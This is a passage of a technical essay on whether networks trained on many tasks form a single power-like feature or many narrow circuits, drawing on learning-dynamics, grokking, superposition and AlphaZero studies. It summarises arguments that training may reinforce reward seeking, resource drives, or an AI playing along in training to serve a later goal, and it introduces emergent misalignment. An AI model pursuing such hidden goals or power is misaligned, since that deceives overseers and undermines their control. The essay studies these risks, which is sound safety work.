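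Training on one task can also speed up learning on another if they share weights. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied a network in which each task connects one kind of input to one kind of output. Each kind of input and output has its own weights, but every task uses the same hidden layer between them. Training on any task changes this shared layer, so it learns faster than weights that serve only one task. If the network contains both shared and dedicated routes, they race to reduce the same error, and the shared routes tend to reduce it first.

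The shared routes won reliably only when the starting weights were small and training covered about 40% of the possible combinations of input and output. With less coverage, the network did well on the tasks it had practiced but not on new combinations. The coverage threshold was the same in two sets of image tasks, one with 1,600 tasks and one with 10,000. If each resource counts as an input and each task as an output, the separate version of the twenty-task example covers only 20 of 400 combinations, or 5%. To reach 40%, each resource would have to matter in eight of the twenty tasks. The comparison is loose because all of Saxe and colleagues' tasks called for the same underlying mapping, so sharing gave the right answer on new combinations, whereas valuing coins in a maze may be a mistake.

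All these results assume ordinary gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimizer used in training DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update so that every pattern in it gets a step of about the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyzed a simplified form of Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. With this form, all patterns grow at the same speed, so a pattern takes time proportional to √s and the weak ones finish first. In the overlapping tasks, the shared pattern would then take √3, or about 1.7, times as long to learn as the narrow ones, which reverses the order found with gradient descent.

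Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether this affects the solution the network reaches. They trained a version of the shared-layer network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output on 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fit the training data perfectly. The SGD network also got the other 35 combinations right, but the Muon network didn't, because it had learned the trained combinations separately. SGD succeeded with 29% coverage, so the 40% threshold isn't universal. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with SGD handled the untrained step of −2 nearly as well as the trained step of 2, while the model trained with the full version of Muon did poorly on −2.

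These are toy tasks, and the authors leave open whether the results hold for larger models. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. The argument therefore works best for an optimizer that developers of large models can't easily use.

### What a head start is worth

Neither rule is learned faster when the tasks and their outputs are separate. When the tasks overlap, the network learns the shared pattern first, but it eventually has to learn the other patterns too in order to fit the data. Learning the shared pattern first affects the final result only if something stops the later features from developing fully.

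One candidate is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Gradient descent learns from errors, so a feature that removes most of the error leaves little for other features to learn from. The effect is especially clear with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For an example with two possible answers, let m measure how strongly the network favors the correct one. The push to improve is then:

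push = 1/(1 + e^m)

At m = 0, when the network is undecided, the push is 0.5. At m = 5 it is about 0.007, which is about 75 times smaller. So if one feature has already made the network confident, a second feature that predicts the same answer barely gets trained.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for two features of unequal strength in a very wide network. When the features overlap in the training examples, increasing the stronger feature's strength reduces how much the fully trained network responds to the weaker one. In an experiment with colored digits, the network had to sort low digits from high ones. Color matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. With ordinary training, the network scored 23.7% on the test. Adding a penalty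 on large outputs, which kept the network from becoming too confident, raised this to 68.4%. The penalized network still learned color, but it also learned shape.

A similar experiment used photographs of celebrities, of which only 0.85% showed blond men. A standard network identified hair color correctly 94.6% of the time overall, but only 40.4% of the time in the group it handled worst. A variant of the penalty, tuned for this task, raised accuracy in that group to 83.2%, so the early feature had kept the standard network from learning something that was already in the data.

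The effect doesn't carry over directly to value functions, because developers often train them with squared error. Under squared error, a linear network learns patterns at right angles independently. In the overlapping tasks, the total is at right angles to every change that leaves the total unchanged. The nineteen narrow patterns therefore take 6.9τ to learn whether or not the network has already learned the total. Starvation would be complete only if the early feature removed all the error, as adding up resources does when the tasks are separate and share one output.

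Learning can also stop in training without a critic. In group relative policy optimization, if every answer in a group earns the same reward, every answer has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore pushes a policy from a shared strategy toward a narrow one only while the shared strategy sometimes fails.

Starvation also favors whichever feature is learned first, which may not be the abstract one. In the digit and celebrity experiments, the network missed the feature that would have worked in new conditions. *Gradient Starvation* discusses a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network could learn chess from the book, but learning to follow the arrows is easier. An agent that sees only pixels could likewise learn to read a coin counter long before it could estimate how many outcomes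 are still reachable. A language model that already has a concept of resources from earlier training wouldn't face the same delay.

Learning a feature early may affect a network's internal activity even when it doesn't determine the final answers. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the features a network learns first tend to be favored in its internal activity. Training the harder feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easier one but didn't eliminate it. So a shared resource feature could remain prominent after the network has learned all the corrections, and someone who found it by probing might overestimate how much it affects the predictions.

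### Corrections that come later

Networks often stop relying on what they learned first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them during training on edited ones. In one edit, they shifted the pixel values of pictures from one class to match the typical values of another, but a person could still see the original object. From roughly step 16 to step 4,096, the networks tended to assign the edited pictures to the second class. This tendency was strongest around step 512 and later faded as the networks came to use more complex patterns.

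Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Pythia language models on text that matched ordinary text only in the frequencies of single words or of pairs of neighboring words. The models got better at predicting such text, then worse. They improved again late in training because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier words. Here a broad early rule was replaced by a more flexible one, not by a collection of narrow rules.

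A closer parallel comes from models that learn a mixture of tasks from examples in their prompts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) contrasts a generalizing predictor, which can handle tasks outside the training set, with a memorizing one, which relies on the tasks seen in training. When the set of training tasks is fixed and training runs long enough, a model behaves first like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. Someone who expects models to end up with narrow rules would predict this shift.

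In the overlapping tasks, though, the shared pattern keeps its strength of 3 while the corrections grow to 1, and the finished network combines them. Gradient descent therefore learns a shared guess plus corrections without any preference for short descriptions.

The network may never learn rare corrections. A correction with strength 0.1 takes about 46τ to learn from the same starting value, and one with strength 0.01 takes about 230τ. If training ends at 50τ, the network will have learned the shared pattern, the nineteen narrow ones and perhaps the first correction, but not the second. The head start therefore matters most in unusual situations where resources stop being useful but training included few examples of this. Having a fourth key when only three chests remain could be one such situation.

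Reinforcement learning makes these timings less certain. The formulas assume fixed data, but an agent produces new data as it improves. An agent that comes to value resources early will collect more of them, so its training will contain more situations with plenty of resources. This could strengthen the shared pattern or expose its mistakes sooner. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work also found stage-like learning curves in reinforcement learning, but their own analysis covers networks that learn from fixed examples.

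### What happens when new tasks keep arriving

In December 2025, two AI safety researchers made a case for general patterns that doesn't depend on which came first. They start from the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside the system caused the rewarded action. A general motivation, such as seeking reward, can cause rewarded actions in every environment, so training strengthens it in all of them. Training strengthens a piecemeal motivation, such as wanting a particular kind of test to pass, only where it applies. In a new environment, the AI has no tailored motivation yet, but if it can work out what would score well, a general motivation will lead it to do that, and training will strengthen that motivation again. The researchers compare this to language models, which learn general patterns of text more than particular passages because the general patterns help with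 so many texts.

For the twenty tasks, the argument depends on what the network can recognize. Suppose a twenty-first task has a resource the network has never seen. In the linear network with separate outputs, the new resource's incoming and outgoing weights are all untrained, so a unit that adds up the other twenty resources doesn't help. With one shared output, the new resource can use outgoing weights that are already large, so the network learns its value without the usual slow start. A network whose world model represents the new object as widening its options would do better still, because it could value the object before earning any reward from it. So the argument favors a shared feature that can properly be called power over a sum of familiar resources.

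The researchers caution that training may involve so few kinds of incentive that a small set of motivations is enough, which could weaken much of this argument. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motivation for each could earn the highest possible reward. For example, 21 motivations or fewer could in principle cover NVIDIA's 21 environments. In that case, new tasks favor a general pattern only if they also bring new kinds of reward.

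The general motivations they describe also differ from a power-like feature. They have in mind an AI that seeks reward itself, or one that plays along in training to serve some later goal. They point out that gathering resources within a task can help to earn reward but isn't enough by itself to earn the most. An agent that only gathered would never open a chest, so training would have to combine gathering with other motivations to spend the resources.

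## Which needs fewer or smaller circuits?

Whether one shared feature is simpler than twenty narrow ones depends on what we count. In the twenty-task example, the shared rule needs fewer circuits because the network builds only one, while the narrow rules need smaller circuits. Both need the same number of connections.

### Units, connections and placements

In the linear network with a separate output for each task, the shared rule needs one hidden unit and the narrow rules need twenty. The shared unit connects to every input and every output, while each narrow unit connects one resource to one output.

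| | Shared rule | Narrow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 1 | 20 |
| Hidden units | 1 | 20 |
| Connections in each circuit | 40 | 2 |
| Connections in total | 40 | 40 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 40 | 40 |
| Placements in a layer of 100 units | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁹ |

The sum of squared weights is what weight decay penalizes. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a unit's effect stays the same if you double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. The cheapest choice makes both sets equally large, and the unit then costs:

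2 × (size of its incoming weights) × (size of its outgoing weights)

Size here means the square root of the sum of squares. The shared unit's squared weights add up to 2 × √20 × √20, or 40. Each narrow unit's add up to 2, so the total for twenty of them is also 40. Arrangements in between, such as five units that each serve four tasks, have the same total. All of the roughly 52 trillion ways to divide twenty tasks into groups tie on both connections and squared weights.

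The tie breaks when the network needs a shared estimate plus a correction for each task. In the overlapping tasks, each task's own resource counted for 1, and every resource, including its own, counted for another 0.1. Twenty narrow units can handle this if each connects to every output, which takes 420 connections. Adding one shared unit for the total reduces this to 80. It also lowers the smallest possible sum of squared weights from about 47 to 44, although the network can also reach 44 by spreading the total over many units.

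### Why more placements don't make a rule more likely

In a layer of 100 units, any unit could implement the shared rule, so it has 100 possible placements. The narrow rule for keys can use any of the 100 units, the one for coins any of the remaining 99, and so on down to 81 for the last rule, which gives 1.3 × 10³⁹ placements. If every placement were equally likely, the narrow rules would be about 10³⁷ times as likely as the shared rule.

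This count treats the unused units as identical, but in practice they all differ, because a unit with zero outgoing weights can still have any incoming weights. Shuffling the 100 units gives 100! different weight settings for either rule. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how the number of these copies grows factorially with width. The factor is the same for both rules, so it cancels out of the comparison. Training can't favor one copy over another, because shuffling the units of the starting network shuffles the trained network in the same way.

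The placements do differ in how much room they leave for the other weights. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked this out for layers of smooth, nonlinear units. For example, a function that needs two units fits into a layer of three in 12 ways. Six of them switch one unit off, and six split one unit's job between two. Each way is a flat region of weight space rather than a single point. With 20 inputs and 20 outputs, each region has at least 20 free dimensions for every unit the function doesn't need. In a layer of 100 units, a function that needs one unit therefore has at least 1,980 free dimensions, and a function that needs 20 has at least 1,600.

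Suppose the error we tolerate confines each of the other weights to a tenth of its range. Each extra free dimension then makes the region ten times larger, so 380 extra dimensions make it 10³⁸⁰ times larger, which is far more than 10³⁷. This still doesn't settle the matter for the twenty tasks, because the results exclude linear units and ReLUs, and in a linear layer of 100 units the two rules have equal learning coefficients. To turn a number of placements into a probability, we need to know how much parameter volume each placement takes up and which ones training reaches.

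Needing fewer circuits doesn't by itself make a rule more likely to be learned. It would if training penalized each additional unit, but ordinary gradient descent has no such penalty. Weight decay is the closest thing to one.

### When weight decay merges units

Suppose two units read the same quantity and each passes it to a different task. If all their weights are 1, the sum of their squared weights is 4. A single unit serving both tasks can do the same work with a sum of 2√2, or about 2.8. Shenouda and colleagues prove that weight decay favors merging two units whenever their incoming weights are close enough.

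They also trained networks with 150 hidden units and three outputs on 50 data points. Training with weight decay left only 5 units active, all shared by the three outputs, while training without any penalty left 130 active. But the researchers had generated the correct answers with a five-unit network, so a small shared set was the right solution. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) reports that weight decay can change what a network learns even when the tasks aren't similar. However, its tasks all label the same data points differently, whereas keys and coins never appear in the same game.

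Keys and coins are also different inputs, so the merger theorem doesn't apply to them. In fact, weight decay is indifferent between the shared and narrow rules. To fit the data, each resource's lists of incoming and outgoing weights must still satisfy bₖ · aₖ = 1. The squares in the two lists then add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when the lists are identical. Twenty tasks therefore cost at least 40, and any network with identical lists reaches this minimum. Its cross-weights are:

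wₖⱼ = aₖ · aⱼ

Each of these can be anything from −1 to 1. Gradient descent from small starting weights already leads to networks of this kind, so weight decay would not push their cross-weights toward either rule.

With ReLUs and amounts that are never negative, the training data don't affect a negative incoming weight for coins, so weight decay shrinks it toward zero. Among networks without constant terms, those with the lowest weight penalty have no negative weights, so every cross-weight lies between 0 and 1. For the maze with 4 keys and 5 coins, such a network predicts a return between 4 and 9. Weight decay therefore fills part of the gap in the case for a power-like feature, because it makes the signs agree, but it doesn't make the cross-weights large.

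A shared feature helps more when the network already has a concept of resources. Suppose one input carries the amount of the current game's resource. A single unit can pass this on to all twenty outputs with squared weights that sum to 2√20, or about 8.9, compared with 40 for twenty units that each read their own resource. But the sum would also be 8.9 if the ready-made input instead represented what the current task requires.

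### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of measure in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* to explain grokking, a network's late improvement on new data. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs with small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

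Varma and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The circuit that memorizes answers needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the circuit that computes them doesn't. Above some critical amount of data, computing should therefore be more efficient. To test this, they took networks that had learned to add perfectly and trained them further on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorizing and their accuracy on new sums fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicted, the strength of weight decay didn't affect this threshold.

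For the twenty tasks, the number of tasks could play the role of the number of examples. Suppose building a concept of resources adds 100 to the sum of squared weights. With N tasks, the sum is 100 + 2√N for the shared rule and 2N for the narrow rules, so the shared rule has the smaller sum from 58 tasks on. If the network already has the concept from earlier training, the shared rule has the smaller sum from the second task on.

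Varma and colleagues say their explanation is incomplete because networks can also make this transition without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which the weights grew during the transition, both on modular addition without weight decay and on handwritten digits with a modified loss. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks without weight decay to imitate the outputs of a teacher that had already generalized. These networks generalized while their weights grew, and they conclude that shrinking weights can't be the main explanation. Without a teacher, however, networks trained on 30% of the data without weight decay didn't generalize within 15,000 steps. The result therefore shows that guidance from a teacher can replace weight decay, but it doesn't show that weight decay has no effect.

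Other evidence supports a role for weight size. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width generalized at similar weight norms, though they took very different amounts of time to do so. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed throughout training, at values up to 15% above or below the usual one. The networks still generalized at every norm, but each 10% increase roughly doubled the time they took. The effect changed when the network contained layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activity, because weight size then no longer sets output size. Large language models generally contain such steps, so it's unclear how well the effect carries over to them.

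Circuit efficiency is also hard to apply to a power-like feature. Varma and colleagues note that efficiency is less well defined when many circuits each contribute part of the answer. A shared guess with many corrections works this way.

The optimizer also affects how many units a circuit uses. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on modular addition and measured the effective number of units in a layer:

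(sum of the units' outgoing weight sizes)² / (sum of their squares)

With a standard version of Adam, the computation used about 154 of 256 units. When the researchers gave every unit a training signal of the same size, it used about 254. The method of addition was the same, and the total size of the weights was nearly the same. A unit tends to fall out of use when its training signal is weak compared with other terms in its update, such as weight decay. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with an older form of weight decay left 24% of these units nearly unused, while AdamW, which applies the decay separately, left 0.9%.

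Even when training concentrates a circuit in few units, the spare units can make it easier to add a narrow circuit for a new task. The concentrated networks learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out ones, and Sager and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the difference to the nearly unused units.

### Adding is cheap, but looking ahead isn't

These counts all assume that the shared feature is a sum. A feature that estimates how many outcomes are still reachable needs a much larger circuit. A circuit's size is the number of operations it performs, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another. Running time is the number of steps a machine takes to perform the operations in sequence. Adding twenty amounts takes about twenty steps in sequence, but a network can do it with one unit in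 one layer.

A measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin counts running time as well as description length:

cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

The time needed to add twenty amounts counts for about 4 bits. Suppose instead that an agent has three possible moves at each turn and a program checks every sequence of moves. Looking ten moves ahead means checking 59,049 sequences, which counts for about 16 bits. Looking forty moves ahead counts for about 63 bits, more than the 61 bits the shared rule saved by not needing a table.

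A better program would record which places it has already reached. In a maze of 1,000 cells with four exits each, it has at most 4,000 exits to check, so Levin's penalty adds only 12 bits. The penalty is therefore small when a program can list all the possible situations, and larger in a game like chess, which has far too many positions to list.

A neural network faces a stricter limit, because a standard transformer passes every input through the same fixed number of layers. It can't simply run longer on a harder maze. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied whether transformers can tell if a path connects two points in a network of points and links. Under standard conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for networks of every size. But for n points, the following number is enough:

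18 + 2 × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up

The method first records which points a single link connects, then repeatedly joins pairs of paths to find all connections of up to two links, then four, then eight, doubling the maximum length each time. Seven doublings cover any route among 128 points, so 32 layers are enough. With 80 layers, the limit rises to about 2.1 billion points.

Depth is therefore less of an obstacle than it first seems, but the method also needs n³ blank positions as scratch space, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. It finds the connections between all pairs of points, so counting the reachable ones would take little extra work. However, it requires a complete map, and an agent that sees only pixels would first have to learn where each move leads.

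Even if a network could compute something, training also may not find it. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a different problem, tracking a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. The models needed about 4.8 more layers to handle sequences twice as long. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle only about seven more rearrangements. For path-finding, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier findings that leading language models are almost perfect on small networks of points, but transformers have more trouble learning the task as these networks grow.

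A critic that reasons in writing, like the one Shan and colleagues trained, has more steps to work with and could list an agent's options over many lines of text. A critic that has to give its estimate in a single pass would gain more from relying on something that takes less computation.

### Cheap stand-ins for power

A money balance is one such stand-in. In a trading game, the network can read it off the screen, and it summarizes many possible purchases in one number. But it is a narrow predictor, and combining it with others, such as keys and free squares, gives the weighted sum again.

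A count of legal moves is more abstract because the same computation works in any game where the network represents the available moves. But the count covers only one move ahead, so in Harris's mazes it would pick out the junctions, where a short-sighted agent had the most POWER, and miss the central cells that mattered over a longer horizon.

For example, suppose one room has four one-way doors, each leading to a closet, and another has two one-way doors, one to a closet and one to a hall with fifty exits to different places. The first room has twice as many legal moves, but the second leads to more than twelve times as many final outcomes. Counting legal moves is even less useful for a language model that can write any word at any point, because the number of moves never changes.

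A heuristic could also replace a more careful calculation that the network has already learned. In Kokotajlo's route to a resource drive, for example, a habit of gathering resources replaces reasoning about them. The habit takes less computation in each situation, but it is wrong where resources no longer help. So a penalty on computation may favor a drive that resembles a desire for power while discouraging an accurate estimate of power.

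### Storing many narrow features in little space

Networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This weakens another argument for one shared feature, that it saves room. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to store three features. It can assign them three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If feature A has the value 1 and the others are zero, reading along A's arrow gives 1, while reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If A and B are both 1, however, their readings each drop to 0.5.

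Sharing space works well for features that are rarely active together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features can share space with little interference, while frequent ones interfere with each other on many examples. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than stored features. Narrow predictors fit this pattern, since a network seldom uses its knowledge of keys and of board games at the same time.

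Twenty narrow features may not need to share dimensions. In the toy model studied in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), features can avoid overlapping as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions. A layer with thousands of dimensions could give each of the twenty resources its own, unless the network needs those dimensions for other things. Even then, there is little pressure to merge the features just to save space.

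Merging two features does help when space is short and they tend to rise and fall together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a network with room for only one of two correlated features, a and b. The network stores their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference. If a and b were keys and coins, the sum would be a small power-like feature. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, all the pairs merged when features were active roughly 25% to 50% of the time, but none did when they were active 5% of the time or less.

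With twenty equally common tasks, each resource appears in 5% of the examples, which is at the edge of the range where features don't merge. Keys and coins never appear together, so their amounts are slightly negatively correlated across the training mix. Merging would be more likely in games where several resources grow together, or with a very small layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a calculation for two features that must share one dimension. If both are important and often active, the network may store their sum even when they are uncorrelated.

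Superposition also provides another explanation for the cross-weights. When the linear network started from small weights, the cross-weights it learned were only the overlap between random directions. A network that slightly values coins in the maze may therefore do so only because its directions for coins and keys overlap, without representing anything they have in common.

The same caution applies to single units. The survey reports that the starting weights or penalties such as weight decay can make a unit respond to several unrelated features, even when the layer has enough dimensions for each to have its own. A unit that responds to keys, coins and free squares could therefore be part of three narrow circuits.

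## What do trained networks learn when tasks share structure?

An experiment could distinguish a power-like feature from a bundle of narrow circuits. Researchers would train one network by reinforcement learning on several games with different resources, such as keys in a maze and coins in a trading game. They would find the internal activity that tracks keys and check whether it also tracks coins. They would then artificially increase that activity and see whether the predicted return rises in both games.

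A short search found no studies that probe value networks or reinforcement-trained language models for resources, options or control. Researchers have probed such systems for other things. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes that predict the future moves of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Studies that look for predictions of success are more relevant here.

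### Predictions of success

Xu and colleagues, who found units that predict whether a language model will answer correctly, also tested how widely those units matter. They silenced the units chosen on mathematics questions in one layer and measured accuracy on five tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
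| Factual recall, first test | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second test | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The units chosen for mathematics also matter for science questions but hardly matter for recalling facts. If they do encode expected success, the model uses them for a family of reasoning tasks rather than for everything it does.

Before the model starts its answer, the chosen units predict only modestly well whether it will be right. Xu and colleagues scored the prediction by how often it ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two tests, the units averaged 0.67, while question length alone averaged 0.62, so at that stage the units may largely be detecting hard questions. By the end of the answer, their scores were mostly above 0.8.

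A simple probe can be enough to read a prediction of value from a model's internal activity. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimated value using a weighted sum of the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and some measures of its uncertainty. These estimates had a correlation of 0.83, while seven more elaborate probes reached only 0.75 to 0.81. So one direction in a model's activity can carry a good deal of information about value, as a single shared feature would need to.

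A feature can be easy to read without influencing behavior, though. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models acting as agents in two environments, a 5-by-5 grid to cross with hidden obstacles and a simulated shopping website. They trained probes to rank the available actions by how well things would go after each. In the grid, the probes found the best move in at least 97% of situations. Yet in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model chose a worse move.

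Pushing the internal activity along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on these choices. A different direction, learned from how the activity changes when the values of actions change, worked better. Pushing along this second direction, with the probe used to decide when to push, raised one model's shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

Luo and colleagues fitted separate probes for the two environments, so their results don't show whether one feature serves both. In the grid, they also defined an action's value by the number of steps left to the goal, which is closer to measuring progress than to measuring resources or options.

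A network can contain a value-like signal without having been trained on rewards. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) compares robot controllers with two vision models, DINOv2, which learned from images, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions. Probes found a value-like signal of similar strength in all of them. The signal remained when the researchers compared only situations from the same task and time step, so the probes weren't just tracking elapsed time. One explanation the paper offers is that parts of each network describe the scene in relation to the goal, and the probe turns that description into a prediction of success.

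Xu and colleagues' results also hint that models inherit predictive units from their base model. They compared two models trained from the same base model in separate rounds of reinforcement learning, and the predictive units overlapped more than chance would explain. Finding a return predictor in a reinforcement-trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the rewards created it.

### A chess network that learned material before mobility

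AlphaZero is the closest existing case of a network that learned power-like predictors from reward alone. DeepMind's program learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In chess, the natural counterpart of resources is material, the combined worth of a player's pieces, and the natural counterpart of options is mobility, how freely those pieces can move. Both are broad predictors of winning.

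McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the part of AlphaZero's network that estimates how a game will turn out. They took six quantities calculated by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and fitted a simple formula that reproduced AlphaZero's estimates from them on 100,000 positions. They repeated this throughout three training runs of a million steps each. The weight on each quantity in the formula shows how much it helps to predict AlphaZero's estimate:

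| Quantity | When it gets a clear weight |
|---|---|
| Material | 2,000 steps |
| Space | 2,000 steps |
| Mobility, king safety and threats | After 8,000 steps, with a large increase only from 32,000 |
| Imbalance | A very small weight at 32,000 steps that soon disappears |

A longer first version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), puts the first use of material at 16,000 steps and of mobility at 32,000. Material comes first in both versions, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

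The theory of learning speed predicts this order if material is the stronger pattern. Material is a weighted sum of piece counts, while mobility depends on where each piece can go. So the network learned the cruder notion of power, a total of resources, before the one that involves options.

Later in training, AlphaZero learned when to give up material. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between versions from different points in training. The version from step 16,000 had only a crude sense of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The version from step 32,000 had a solid grasp of material but underestimated the attacks of the version from step 64,000, which sacrificed material for long-term gains. The step-64,000 version won 79 of their 100 games and lost one. By step 128,000, AlphaZero could judge which of these attacks would succeed, so it sometimes took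 the offered material, defended well and won. This history is better described as a broad first guess followed by corrections than as a single feature or a set of unrelated rules.

The network also contains a great deal of specific knowledge besides the broad predictors. Probes could detect in it whether a player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Some of what it learned differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, two of four runs gave one standard reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply almost as high a probability, although many experts consider the two replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to break the network's activity into recurring patterns, and couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some of that activity may represent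 knowledge that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games.

Even material isn't a single quantity inside AlphaZero. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score, which also depends on where the pieces stand, became harder to read from the later layers, while the simple difference in piece counts became easier to read with depth. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero represents material differently from Stockfish.

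The chess results are limited evidence about a power-like feature. Material predicts the network's estimate, but the network might be using something correlated with material instead. A more serious limit is that the network played only chess. Pawns, rooks and queens all help to win the same game, so the rewards determine their relative values. Nothing in chess corresponds to a coin in a maze, so there is no cross-weight to measure.

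### Training on many tasks can create shared features

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained networks on many yes-or-no tasks at once. Each input depended on five underlying quantities, which could stand for things like the color and shape of a berry. The researchers scrambled these quantities so that a simple readout trained on some inputs would fail on others. The answer to each task, such as whether a berry is edible, depended on a randomly chosen weighted sum of the five quantities.

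Johnston and Fusi call a feature abstract if a readout trained in half of the situations also works in the other half. For example, a readout trained to tell red berries from blue ones using only round berries should also work on long ones. For a power-like feature to be abstract in this sense, a readout trained on some games would have to work on others.

A network trained on one task kept little except the answer to that task. With more tasks, it formed abstract features of all five quantities. Johnston and Fusi measured how many tasks this took, first for a new yes-or-no question and then for the exact value of one of the quantities:

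| Training | Over 90% correct on a new question | Over 80% of a quantity's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 8 tasks | 9 tasks |
| Each example gives the answer to only one task | 11 tasks | 14 tasks |
| Each task covers only some of the situations | 14 tasks | 14 tasks |

The last row is the most relevant to an agent that plays many games, because keys matter only in some situations and coins only in others. The network could still combine what it learned from separate tasks, but it needed more tasks to do so.

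Their explanation also indicates how many features to expect. In a simplified version of the network, training strengthens a part of the internal activity with about this many dimensions:

dimensions = the smaller of (number of tasks, number of underlying quantities)

Ten tasks that depend on five quantities therefore produce about five dimensions. Twenty tasks that reward twenty unrelated resources would produce about twenty, because the network would have nothing to merge. It would compress everything into one dimension only if all the tasks depended on the same quantity. So the claim that training on many tasks creates shared features is much weaker than the claim that it creates one shared feature.

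Tasks can also be too unrelated to share any structure. Johnston and Fusi made a second kind of task by dividing the space of situations into blocks and labeling each block yes or no at random. Networks trained only on these tasks didn't form abstract features of the five quantities. But networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks and more than 45 random ones still formed the abstract features, though somewhat weaker. Johnston and Fusi explain that the ordinary tasks use a common structure, while each random task adds a small part of its own. The result is a shared core with narrow additions, as in chess.

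These networks share a description of the situation, not an estimate of how good it is. If a yes counts as a good outcome, more of any one quantity is good in about half the tasks and bad in the other half, because the weights in each task are random. The correlation between the values in two tasks therefore averages zero, and by the earlier formula the best task-blind predictor would explain only about a tenth of the variance across ten tasks. So the networks formed highly reusable features even though nothing like general-purpose value existed in this setting.

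Johnston and Fusi also trained a version with reinforcement learning, and abstract features again appeared after about ten tasks. But they gave each task its own critic, so the shared features were in the actor. They did not test what a single critic would learn from predicting reward in all ten tasks.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) extends the result to recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. It finds that when these networks learn several tasks, they also form shared features that describe the underlying quantities of the situation, because each task keeps the network from fitting its features too closely to the other tasks.

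### Some shared features exist before the new training starts

The concepts that a language model brings from its earlier training could also supply a shared feature ready-made. The best evidence that narrow training can reuse an existing shared structure comes from emergent misalignment. This is what happens when researchers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and it starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. (Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller dataset.)

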